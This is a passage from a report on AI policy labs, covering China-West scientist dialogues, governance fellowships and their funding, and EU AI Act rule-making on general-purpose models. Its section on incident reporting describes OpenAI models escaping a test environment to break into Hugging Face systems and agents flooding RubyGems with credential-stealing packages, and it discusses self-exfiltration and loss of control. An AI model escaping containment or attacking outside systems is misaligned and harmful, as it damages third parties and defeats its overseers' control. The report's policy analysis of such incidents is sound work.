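Evangelista found that in the Soviet Union one scientist with the leader's ear could achieve more than many outsiders. If the same holds for China, the dialogues' access to its leaders matters a great deal. On 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue, the city's Party Secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts. Chen is also a member of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that he called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development and encouraged the experts to collaborate. That is impressive access, but Chen may also have met Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to help attract AI companies to the city.

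Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo directly on AI in April 2025, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, and warned at the Shanghai conference that systems able to improve themselves could escape control. He is not listed among the signatories of the Shanghai statement. His case suggests that concern about loss of control had also reached the Chinese leadership outside the dialogues, so the scientists who took part in them may have been telling officials what those officials had already heard from others in China.

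In July 2023, three months before scientists met at Ditchley Park for the first dialogue, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI.

There is less evidence about the American side. All five dialogues took place in Britain, China or Italy, and the organisers describe no meetings with senior officials in Washington comparable to those in Beijing and Shanghai. They briefed policymakers in Venice but do not say which governments those policymakers came from. The organisers had better access to China than to the United States, which was a limitation if the red lines needed the support of both.

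### The Beijing red lines in official texts

The Beijing statement clearly completes the first of the four steps of influence, since the scientists produced a specific text. The best evidence for the second step, that officials used the text, is *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Its notes cite both the Ditchley and Beijing statements by name, which is the clearest trace of the red lines in an official publication. The evidence is modest, because a citation in a survey does not commit any government to anything.

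The statement may have influenced an earlier decision, made at the Seoul summit two months after the Beijing meeting. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU listed systems that replicate themselves without explicit human approval as a possible source of severe risk, which is very close to the first Beijing line. However, model evaluators had been testing for autonomous replication since 2023, so the ministers' drafters could have taken the idea from them. China did not sign the ministers' statement, so even if the wording came from the Beijing statement, it did not become common ground between the two powers.

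Similar wording can also be misleading. In Venice the scientists called AI safety a "global public good". The Chinese action plan of July 2025, which the news site Huanqiu published in full, applied almost the same Chinese term to AI itself. A government can call AI a public good because it wants everyone to share in the benefits, without accepting any restriction on dangerous models. A year later, the chair's statement from the same Shanghai conference called for AI to always remain under human control and mentioned threats to critical infrastructure, as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) records. Both points are in the London statement, but by then they were also in many other texts.

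The red lines gained more supporters outside government. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal, asks for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", much as the Shanghai signatories did.

The statement would count as changing conduct only if it led developers or governments to act differently. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CAICT and several Chinese institutions published a new framework of safety commitments for companies. The Chinese news site ITHome reports that it added international cooperation and risks from frontier AI to commitments that the industry had made in December 2024. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT had just signed the scientists' statement, so the two groups knew of each other's work. But a framework published one day later must have been largely finished before the scientists agreed on their text. The framework's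 drafters and the dialogue may have influenced each other equally.

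## Training, staff exchange and funding, 2018 to 2026

Policy labs train newcomers, teach officials and diplomats, and lend staff to governments. Private donors fund much of this work and much of the research. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, grew partly out of a training programme. GovAI, the centre that left Oxford in 2021, counts the forum's founders among the alumni of its programmes.

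### Research fellowships

GovAI's seasonal fellowship lasts three months. Fellows research a topic of their choice under supervision, attend seminars and question sessions with experts, and meet people who work in the field. Some are starting their careers and others are changing careers. Calvin Duff spent ten years in the British Foreign Office before his fellowship, during which he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

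GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 81 fellows for that year, up from 36, in two London groups and a first one in Washington, although the director's note in the same report gives the total as 74. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000, so about one applicant in 220 got a place. Applications to a similar fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI rose from 638 to 6,089, according to the institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Many people presumably apply to both fellowships, but each has far more applicants than places.

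About 60% of GovAI's alumni are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Fellows from the 2025 cohorts went to the UK's AI Security Institute, think tanks, and the AI developers Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI doesn't say how many went to each, so it is unclear how many of the 60% went into government.

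### Courses for officials and diplomats

GovAI also runs a part-time policy course. The autumn 2026 edition was free, lasted twelve weeks, and was for people working in the American government or at think tanks. Each week, participants had three hours of reading and two hours of live sessions after work, where they could question experts. Sixteen people completed the 2025 edition, but GovAI does not report what they did next. In a survey, 90% of respondents said they would strongly recommend that edition.

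Diplomats usually receive shorter training. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank founded in 2021, teaches diplomats and civil servants about the risks of frontier AI and the options for governing it, and connects them with technical experts, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Geneva is a convenient place for this work because most countries already have diplomats there.

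Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, gave officials from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) four days of online training in December 2025. *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (Clingendael, 2026) lists national security and regional cooperation among the topics. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, brings women diplomats to Geneva for a week to learn about the technical, legal and policy sides of AI, according to its call for applications on Opportunities for Africans. A diplomat can learn what a compute threshold is in four days or a week, but probably can't learn enough to judge whether a particular threshold would cover a dangerous model.

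The published results of such courses are mostly headcounts. According to a notice on the website eTrade for all, Diplo Academy, another training provider, reached 225 people through eight tailored courses in 2025. The figure shows demand, but not whether participants negotiated differently afterwards.

Crisis exercises bring officials and company staff together to work on a problem. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, held in Washington in April 2025. The organisers presented their research and then took participants through scenarios about AI and conflict. IST's *Annual Report 2025* includes testimonials about another event that year, which a leader at a frontier AI developer said "had a profound influence on the direction of our research". If this is true, the event changed what the developer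 did, and there is no such evidence for the courses. However, the speaker is anonymous and the organiser chose the quotation.

### Placements in government

GovAI had 15 research scholars in 2025, each staying for a year. Some worked part-time or full-time on secondment to the British technology ministry or the OECD, where two supported the Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI does not say how many went to the ministry, how long they stayed, what they worked on or who paid them. It names the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and Microsoft as later employers of its scholars, but does not report outcomes for secondees separately.

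Placing staff in government is the most direct way for a lab to influence a decision, because the secondee may write the memo that the lab could otherwise only hope an official would read. This influence is hard to trace, since ministries publish under their own names. Markus Anderljung, now GovAI's director of policy and research, was once a senior AI policy specialist on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office. His biography lists the job title but no decision he influenced.

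### Why alumni counts do not show an effect on policy

Fellowships that reject more than 99% of applicants choose people who would probably have done well anyway, so measuring what the fellowship adds requires a comparison group. Suppose GovAI picked 160 finalists and gave 80 of them places by lot, and a year later 60% of the fellows and 45% of the other finalists worked in AI governance. Counting alumni would attribute 48 careers to the fellowship, but 36 of those people would have entered the field without it, so the fellowship added 12.

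Those twelve careers would affect policy only if at least one of the twelve people changed a decision that whoever else might have been hired would have left alone. A career can also count as a success without leading to a ministry. GovAI's *Michael Bennett* (2026) profiles a political philosopher who left a university lectureship, became a GovAI fellow in early 2026 and now helps run the fellowships. His own job is in training, though he may train people who later advise governments.

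Adding up the alumni of several programmes also counts some people twice. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including GovAI's, found that 21.5% of fellows had done more than one fellowship. About 20% of fellows at ERA, which offers an eight-week summer fellowship, went on to another. The author thought this inefficient, though a second fellowship may make sense for someone moving from technical research to policy.

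Some organisers admit the limits of their data. When ERA introduced a set of alumni profiles, it warned that they were not meant as proof of the programme's impact. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses survey responses from 123 alumni of MATS, a large technical fellowship. It cautions that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that respondents' opinions of how much MATS had helped them are subjective.

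### How people move between employers

After her fellowship, one ERA alumna worked with the UN and the American government, then moved to GovAI, and is now at Microsoft, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. Such paths are common because these employers need similar people. An AI safety institute gets staff who can explain test results to ministers. A developer gets people who know what regulators are likely to ask. A policy lab learns from former officials what a ministry can use and when it needs it, and a university gets teachers with recent practical experience.

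The exchange of staff is uneven because developers can pay more and have better computers. A small lab may spend a year of donated money training a researcher whom a large company then hires. The lab gains a contact inside the company, and the company may become more careful, but the lab has to train someone else.

Some people take a post at a second organisation without leaving their first. Lennart Heim works at RAND and is also an adjunct fellow at GovAI. Imperial College London's *2026 fellows* lists Sofka Brown, who is also a technology adviser at the British Foreign Office. GovAI's board includes the interim head of Georgetown's CSET and the director of an AI programme at Cambridge, so people from several of the field's early centres help oversee one another's work.

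Overlapping roles make influence harder to trace. Robert Trager helps lead an Oxford AI governance programme and is also GovAI's international governance lead. In its 2025 governance report, the ITU thanks him and his team for advice on its AI Governance Dialogue. The report also cites the Beijing statement on red lines, which Trager had signed, but this may only be because a signatory pointed it out.

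Staff moves can also create conflicts of interest. GovAI's researchers comment on companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will do about dangerous models, and also advise officials who are trying to understand them. Some of these researchers may hope to work for the same companies later. GovAI has nevertheless published criticism of frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has released, though outsiders cannot tell whether its researchers have held back other criticism.

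### Where the money comes from

A lab can be paid by governments, universities, donors or companies, and each has its own drawback:

| Source | What a lab gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract or subsidy | Steady income and access to officials | The payer often sets the question and may dislike the answer |
| University | Credibility, offices and students | Slow procedures and little control over hiring |
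| Philanthropy | Freedom from both government and industry | Dependence on what a few donors care about |
| Company gift | Money and contacts from those who build the models | Less credibility when it judges the donor |

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which trains diplomats and hosts dialogues, is close to the government model. Switzerland supports it, and 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva govern it (GCSP, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Diplomats from rival countries can attend without seeming to take sides, but a centre governed by so many states is unlikely to accuse one of them of breaking an agreement.

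Courses can also charge fees. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Essentials* offers diplomats and civil servants two-day modules for 880 Swiss francs each. Fees show whether ministries think a course is worth paying for, but they exclude delegations with small budgets.

Governments fund less outside research on AI risk than their public concern might suggest. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) compares several countries. Britain has one of the most developed sets of public grants, and Canada's research council funds projects jointly with the country's signals-intelligence agency. The American and Japanese institutes test models themselves but do not fund outside research. The US National Science Foundation supports university work, but its budget has come under pressure.

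Companies have given much less than foundations. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors put a little over $10 million into a pooled AI Safety Fund. Pooling makes it harder for one company to reward or punish a grantee, but developers still share an interest in lenient rules. The Safe AI Forum avoids this conflict of interest by refusing developers' money.

Philanthropy pays for most of the rest. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and about 60% went on staff, including the fellows. It names three main funders: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy. Smaller donors gave through online platforms. GovAI lists no company or government among its donors for the year.

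GovAI also doesn't publish how much each donor gave, but Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a grant of $2.8 million, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That equals 24% of GovAI's spending in 2025, although the money may have been meant for more than one year. Open Philanthropy had also supported GovAI the month before.

### What RAND disclosed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to check whether countries keep such agreements. It came from a centre at RAND, a think tank that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War and now also studies AI. The centre started the project on its own initiative and funded it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The paper names ten donors and advisers who made or recommended the gifts: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Effektiv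 Spenden, the Waking Up Foundation, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of one of the Cambridge centres.

The note also directs readers to a complete list on RAND's website and promises that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

The note names ten donors, which is more than many think tanks disclose, but it gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor gave most of the money. The donors may also not be independent of each other. Good Ventures made its GovAI grant on Open Philanthropy's advice, so the two names may refer to a single gift. Longview also both makes grants and advises other donors.

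The promise covers findings and recommendations but not the choice of subject, where a donor's influence is likely to be greatest. Baker and colleagues mention that Longview announced funding in 2025, expected to total $2 million to $10 million, for research on mechanisms built into computer hardware, some of which could help with verification. They also call for more funding for verification research and name philanthropists as a possible source. At least one of RAND's donors was therefore already interested in the subject. This is not evidence that the results are biased, and they acknowledge that much of the technology does not yet exist and that verification could be abused.

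### The criticism of 2023

In 2023, critics in the American press argued that a few wealthy donors worried about extreme risks, such as human extinction, had gained too much influence over AI policy. They said the donors funded the research that officials read and helped pay for people who worked in government. Officials might then hear a lot about hypothetical disasters and too little about harms AI was already causing.

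There are three main replies to concerns about donor influence. The first is that donors don't dictate results, as RAND promises in its note. The second is that governments had too few people who understood AI, and were free to ignore those they were offered. The third is that hardly anyone else was willing to pay for work on severe risks.

The disclosed facts support critics who say that funding is concentrated. Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million in grants related to AI risk by 2023, when four large developers and their partners started their fund with about $10 million. Longview and Open Philanthropy supported both GovAI and the RAND centre. The Paris Peace Forum attributes much of the field's growth after 2016 to one foundation, whose strategic preferences shaped fellowships, academic grants and new organisations at the same time.

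The same facts support the donors' point that there was little alternative funding. Governments had paid for little of this research before Britain set up the first national AI safety institute in late 2023. Without the donors, there would probably have been less research rather than a more balanced set of funders. This explains how funding became so concentrated, but the donors' preferences still mattered.

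The evidence on the choice of topics is mixed. GovAI's work in 2025 covered the danger of biological attacks, but also the effect of AI on jobs, its use by lawyers and the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A donor interested only in extinction would have had little reason to pay for the work on data centres. However, GovAI had broadened its work by then, so its 2025 programme is weak evidence of how it chose topics in 2018 or 2023.

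The charge about government staffing is the hardest to test. GovAI's alumni work at the AI Security Institute and in the US Senate, but no published data show how many took government jobs or which decisions they affected. Funders do have a direct role in one part of the training. Outside organisations, including Longview, Coefficient Giving and the AI Security Institute, have proposed projects for the fellowship's applied track, which is for people interested in jobs such as communications or fundraising. A fellow can therefore spend three months on a task suggested by one of GovAI's donors. GovAI is open about this, and the work isn't research, but critics had this kind of link in mind.

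The critics were right about where the money came from and probably right that it affected which questions researchers asked. They have not shown that it changed a government decision, but RAND's promise does not rule out that it did. Labs could settle part of the dispute by publishing the size of each gift and, for every placement, the host, the dates and who paid the salary.

### Few funders, and gaps between them

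Dependence on a few donors is also risky for the labs. The research fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, then shut down when the exchange collapsed in 2022. Its grantees suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was prepared to fund them all.

In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings governments and others together on international problems, published a paper on research into AI and cyberattacks, which falls between two groups of funders. The Forum had consulted researchers and funders in ten countries jointly with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. AI safety donors mostly support work on how models behave, while cybersecurity donors fund the protection of networks and infrastructure. Research on how much a new model would help a hacker may be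 too applied for AI safety donors and too speculative for cybersecurity donors.

The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million on cybersecurity policy over about ten years. When it ended the programme in 2023, no other funder replaced it at the same scale. In July 2026 the foundation announced a new five-year, $100 million programme that includes protecting critical infrastructure against threats from AI.

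Grants are also slow to arrive. An American funder told the Forum that five months from the call for proposals to payment was a best case, partly because the board had to approve each decision. In late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By early 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, the length of those tasks would roughly double during even a five-month grant process.

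The Forum's most striking figure is less reliable. The Forum claims that for every $1 of philanthropic money spent on safety and security research, about $400 is invested in making AI more capable. But its notes list about $200 million a year for the research and hundreds of billions for AI development, which implies a ratio of at least $1,000 to $1, a larger imbalance than the Forum claims.

The Forum concludes that the way funders divide money is a bigger problem than a shortage of it. It wants funders and researchers to agree on a joint list of priorities, and planned to present the first results in November 2026. It also describes methods from other fields, such as drawing lots among good proposals that reviewers cannot rank. The joint list would help researchers whose work falls between fields, but it could make funding even harder to find for labs with unpopular ideas. When one funder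 rejects them, these labs can now try another with different priorities, an option they may lose if all funders adopt the same list.

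## Policy labs in European rule-making, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the summits, the European Union's AI Act gave policy labs a binding law with many details still to settle. The Act states the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models in a few pages and leaves the practical details to later documents. Outside experts helped to write the most important of these, the Code of Practice. They can also answer the European Commission's consultations, apply for contracts to test models, and serve on advisory bodies. The largest of these bodies is an Advisory Forum with 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). A smaller scientific panel can formally warn the Commission about a model.

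### Writing the Code of Practice

The Code describes how a developer can comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A company that does not sign it must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

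The Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. They published a first draft in November 2024, two more by March 2025 and the final version in July 2025, after comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safety measures. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally, so a policy lab had a staff member among the drafters. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament and took part in the technical negotiations on the Act, credited the vice-chairs' expertise and long hours with much of the Code's adoption.

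GovAI's claim that the Code drew on its researchers' expertise is therefore credible, and this is better evidence than a citation that their expertise was used. It is still hard to attribute any particular clause to GovAI, because the chairs wrote the text together and revised it in response to hundreds of comments.

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final list leaves out discrimination and the automation of AI research, though signatories must still look for other systemic risks. Loss of control, which many policy labs had worked on for years, stayed in every draft. But it was already in the first one, so comparing the drafts cannot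 show who put it there.

The final text also creates work for outside testers. Signatories normally have to let independent evaluators test a new model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories could often rely on the second exception while few organisations can do such tests.

### Which incidents companies must report

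After the Code was finished, policy labs turned to how the Commission should interpret it. A real case soon tested the duty to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines whether the duty required OpenAI to report it.

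The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but did not adapt the definition. Of the four harms it lists, only harm to property plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

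The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts, also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. These breaches include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters, which means copying them out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that the word "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Measure 9.3 of the Code similarly requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach to which their model directly or indirectly led, with a first report due within five days.

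Another difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and the main attacker was an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, also took part. LawAI reasons that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report omitting the internal model would have been of little use. If only internal models had been involved, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

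OpenAI did not report an earlier incident to the AI Office. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI wants the AI Office to state that attacks by models count as incidents, and to extend reporting to near misses that reveal a higher systemic risk and to internal models whose actions have a substantial impact in the EU. It also suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

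Under the last proposal, a company could escape a penalty it deserved by reporting a serious failure. The case for clearer definitions is much stronger, because a company's lawyers can currently decide that an attack on other people's computers is not a serious incident.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

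National authorities supervise many other uses of AI, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. It has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust". Companies that signed will therefore mostly face questions about the Code's wording, so the experts who shaped that wording had more influence than the Code's voluntary status suggests.

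The Hugging Face case was an early opportunity to use the new powers. LawAI records OpenAI's report to the AI Office but does not mention the Office responding with a formal demand for documents, an order to take measures or a fine.

### The scientific panel

The Commission also has a group of outside experts who can ask it to act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and 60 members were appointed on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them, and help national authorities that ask for support.

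National quotas for the panel were controversial. At least four-fifths of its members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country and, where suitable candidates apply, at least one from each. Zenner wrote that member states had pressed for these quotas, and he doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a leading expert on advanced AI. He feared "a panel of retirees" and wanted specialists, including people in their twenties and thirties, who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that develop them.

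Both sides got some of what they wanted. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least one member from every EU country, and 49 of the 60 members count towards the four-fifths rule, one more than the minimum. The panel also includes the kind of evaluators Zenner wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI. Bengio and Anderljung are members too. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Two of the centre's other researchers and two of its former members are also on the panel, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *CFI members appointed to EU scientific panel*.

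The panel's strongest instrument is the "qualified alert". It can send one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), is as follows:

1. Members prepare an alert, on their own initiative if they wish, with the facts and reasons behind it.
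2. A simple majority of the members approves it. With 60 members, this takes 31 votes.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks start only once it has received it.
4. If the Office goes ahead, it informs the board of member states, and three panel members advise on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

Experts may also need documents that only the developer has. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask the Commission to request them if at least a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office can still refuse. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task may read any documents the developer provides.

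A majority of the panel can force the Office to examine a danger but not to act on it. For example, a member who suspects that a new model can copy itself to outside servers could persuade 30 colleagues to support an alert based on published tests, and the Office could still decide that the evidence is too weak. To get the developer's own test results, she would have to be the rapporteur on a relevant task and win the support of at least a third of the panel.

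On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission lists these subjects but no conclusions or alert. Policy labs had worked on the same subjects for years, but that summer's incidents would have put loss of control on the agenda even without the labs' work.

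### The GPAI Policy Lab

Tom David, one of France's three panel members, is co-founder and chief executive of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (GPAI Policy Lab), a non-profit based in Puteaux, just outside Paris. The lab studies loss of control and other risks of frontier models, ways to verify claims about them, and what might bring countries to cooperate, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*. David is a research affiliate of the initiative.

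His background is in French public security and AI safety. He worked on crisis management in a prefect's office, at the research centre of the Gendarmerie (the French military police) and at Institut Montaigne, a think tank in Paris. He then took part in MATS, the technical fellowship, and co-founded PRISM Eval, which tests frontier systems for safety. According to the Oxford profile, France's defence innovation agency and military cyber command have recognised his work, but the profile gives no reason.

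Before the Paris summit of February 2025, David sought money to pay two collaborators for six months. His request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Hiring AI policy collaborators to prepare France AI Action Summit*, explains that he was missing opportunities for lack of time. With a small team, he would answer more requests, write more articles and give decision-makers reliable information about AI. He thought governments might make substantial commitments at the summit, but they did not. The request is good evidence of his intentions and implies that people were already asking for his help, but it does not name any official who did.

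David's public writing partly aims to correct exaggerations. In an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, he reported that two widely shared figures, 10 trillion parameters and a training cost of $10 billion, had no identifiable source. He described the model's hacking abilities as a significant leap, but in line with earlier models. He also noted that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threats covered by its safety policy. His other posts include a workshop report on how to benchmark AI and a call from the AI Office for organisations that evaluate models, which had to be based in Europe or have a European leader to apply. Such a post is useful to a testing company that would otherwise miss the deadline, but it does not amount to shaping a rule.

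The lab's effect on governments is much harder to establish. It has not given the job board makesense any measurement of its impact, and details of its funders, courses and briefings for officials are hard to find in English or French. David's seat on the panel is the clearest sign that officials value the lab's expertise, though the Commission appointed him as an individual and not as the lab's representative.

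Three other organisations do related work. SaferAI, also French, rates how well companies manage risk, so its audience includes those companies and their investors. CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines and in that respect is closer to a campaign group. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels studies several emerging technologies and has advised on how to set up a European AI laboratory. The GPAI Policy Lab has a narrower subject than the Brussels centre and relies more visibly on one person's contacts.

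### Rules for its own use of AI

The lab has documented one aspect of its work unusually well. GPAI Policy Lab's *Protecting Cognitive Integrity* is an English translation of its internal rules on how staff may use AI. The lab fears that people who consult capable models every day will gradually lose the judgement that their work depends on, and that they may not notice. It set four restrictions:

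- **Value judgements.** Staff may ask a model for arguments on each side, but not whether the lab should publish a note or who is right in a disagreement.
- **Feelings and relationships.** They may ask it to make a difficult message clearer, but not whether they are right to be annoyed with a colleague. Metaphysical conversations with AI are also off limits at work.
- **Long sessions alone.** After 90 minutes with AI on a consequential question, they have to stop if they have not talked to a person. Mechanical work such as formatting is exempt.
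- **First steps.** They have to start reasoning about a problem themselves before they turn to AI.

Staff also watch each other for warning signs, such as written work that stays as good or improves while its author becomes less able to defend it aloud. This would be a serious failing in a policy lab, because an official who calls with a question wants to speak to someone who understands the memo.

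Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, raised several objections. One, with a friend's permission, had shown Claude a frustrating conversation between them and found its diagnosis of the misunderstanding helpful. A reader also suggested that complaining to an AI first might make a later talk with a colleague calmer, especially if the whole team has taken sides. Repeatedly drafting, asking for criticism and redrafting can easily take more than 90 minutes and still improve the argument. The rule on first steps is also unclear about whether staff may show a model half-formed thoughts and ask it for relevant papers.

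Another commenter suspected that the ban on using AI to settle disputes protected office politics from a neutral judge. David replied that this did not describe the lab at all. One reader followed a stricter rule and let AI write none of his text or code.

The lab asked for such criticism and called the rules a first version. It based them on "some empirical evidence", its own discussions and its expectations about future models. It argued that too much caution would do less harm than too little. That may be true of the ban on outsourcing value judgements, which takes little time to follow. The 90-minute limit is more arbitrary, and the lab offers no data on whether any of the rules work.

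The rules also matter for the lab's independence. If its staff used a company's model to frame a question about that company, they would introduce a bias that no declaration of interests would reveal.

### Can the head of a lab advise a regulator?

David leads an organisation that wants governments to cooperate on controlling AI, and he also advises a regulator that has to decide how strict to be. The panel's rules allow him to hold both roles, though an earlier draft might not have.

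In October 2024 the Commission proposed that panel members should have no conflict of interest at all. The next month, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) supported a strict approach in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), which urged the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) explains that the final rules of March 2025 instead narrowed the condition to independence from AI providers, and do not expressly treat work for a think tank as compromising. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, also reported significant changes on conflicts of interest. Comparing the draft, the ICCL's submission and the final text does not show who persuaded the Commission.

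Under the final regulation, a panel member may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence". The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excludes anyone in a contractual relationship with a provider, without this qualification. Read literally, it would exclude an expert who pays for a chatbot subscription. The regulation's wording is more sensible, but it leaves the Commission to decide whether, for example, a paid contract to test a company's model could affect an expert's independence. Neither text makes clear whether a contract held by an organisation that the expert founded would count.

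Candidates must also declare other interests. They must list any job, consultancy or unpaid post they held in the past five years at an organisation with an interest in the panel's field, including non-profits. They must also list decisions they took part in there, financial support for themselves or their research organisation, and relevant circumstances of close relatives. A conflict of interest includes any interest that others might reasonably perceive as compromising. The Commission publishes the declarations, so a policy lab's funders may be easier to find in them than on its own website. Members who break the rules can be removed from the panel.

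Article 68(4) of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, including, in David's case, his own lab and its donors. He must keep what he learns from confidential documents out of the lab's publications, but it could still influence his choice of the lab's next project.

The ICCL does not think such rules are enough. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it argues that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission cannot "actively manage" the resulting conflicts. It also warns that companies will get decisions overturned in court if the panel is not objectively impartial. This legal risk exists even without industry money, because a developer ordered to withdraw a model could point out that an expert behind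 the decision had already condemned the model in public.

Zenner is more relaxed about industry ties. Many of the best experts have had research grants or testing contracts from industry, and he accepts this as long as enough panel members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. By the same reasoning, a few members with strong views on extreme risks would do no harm if others disagreed with them.

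His argument works well for alerts, where each member has one of 60 votes. It works less well for the panel's other tasks, which a rapporteur and two contributors usually carry out, because one person with a fixed view has much more weight among three. The Commission is supposed to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns these tasks, and it could keep members away from questions on which their own organisations have campaigned. But it could not exclude everyone with a published opinion, because nearly all the people who know most about loss of control have written about what to do about it.

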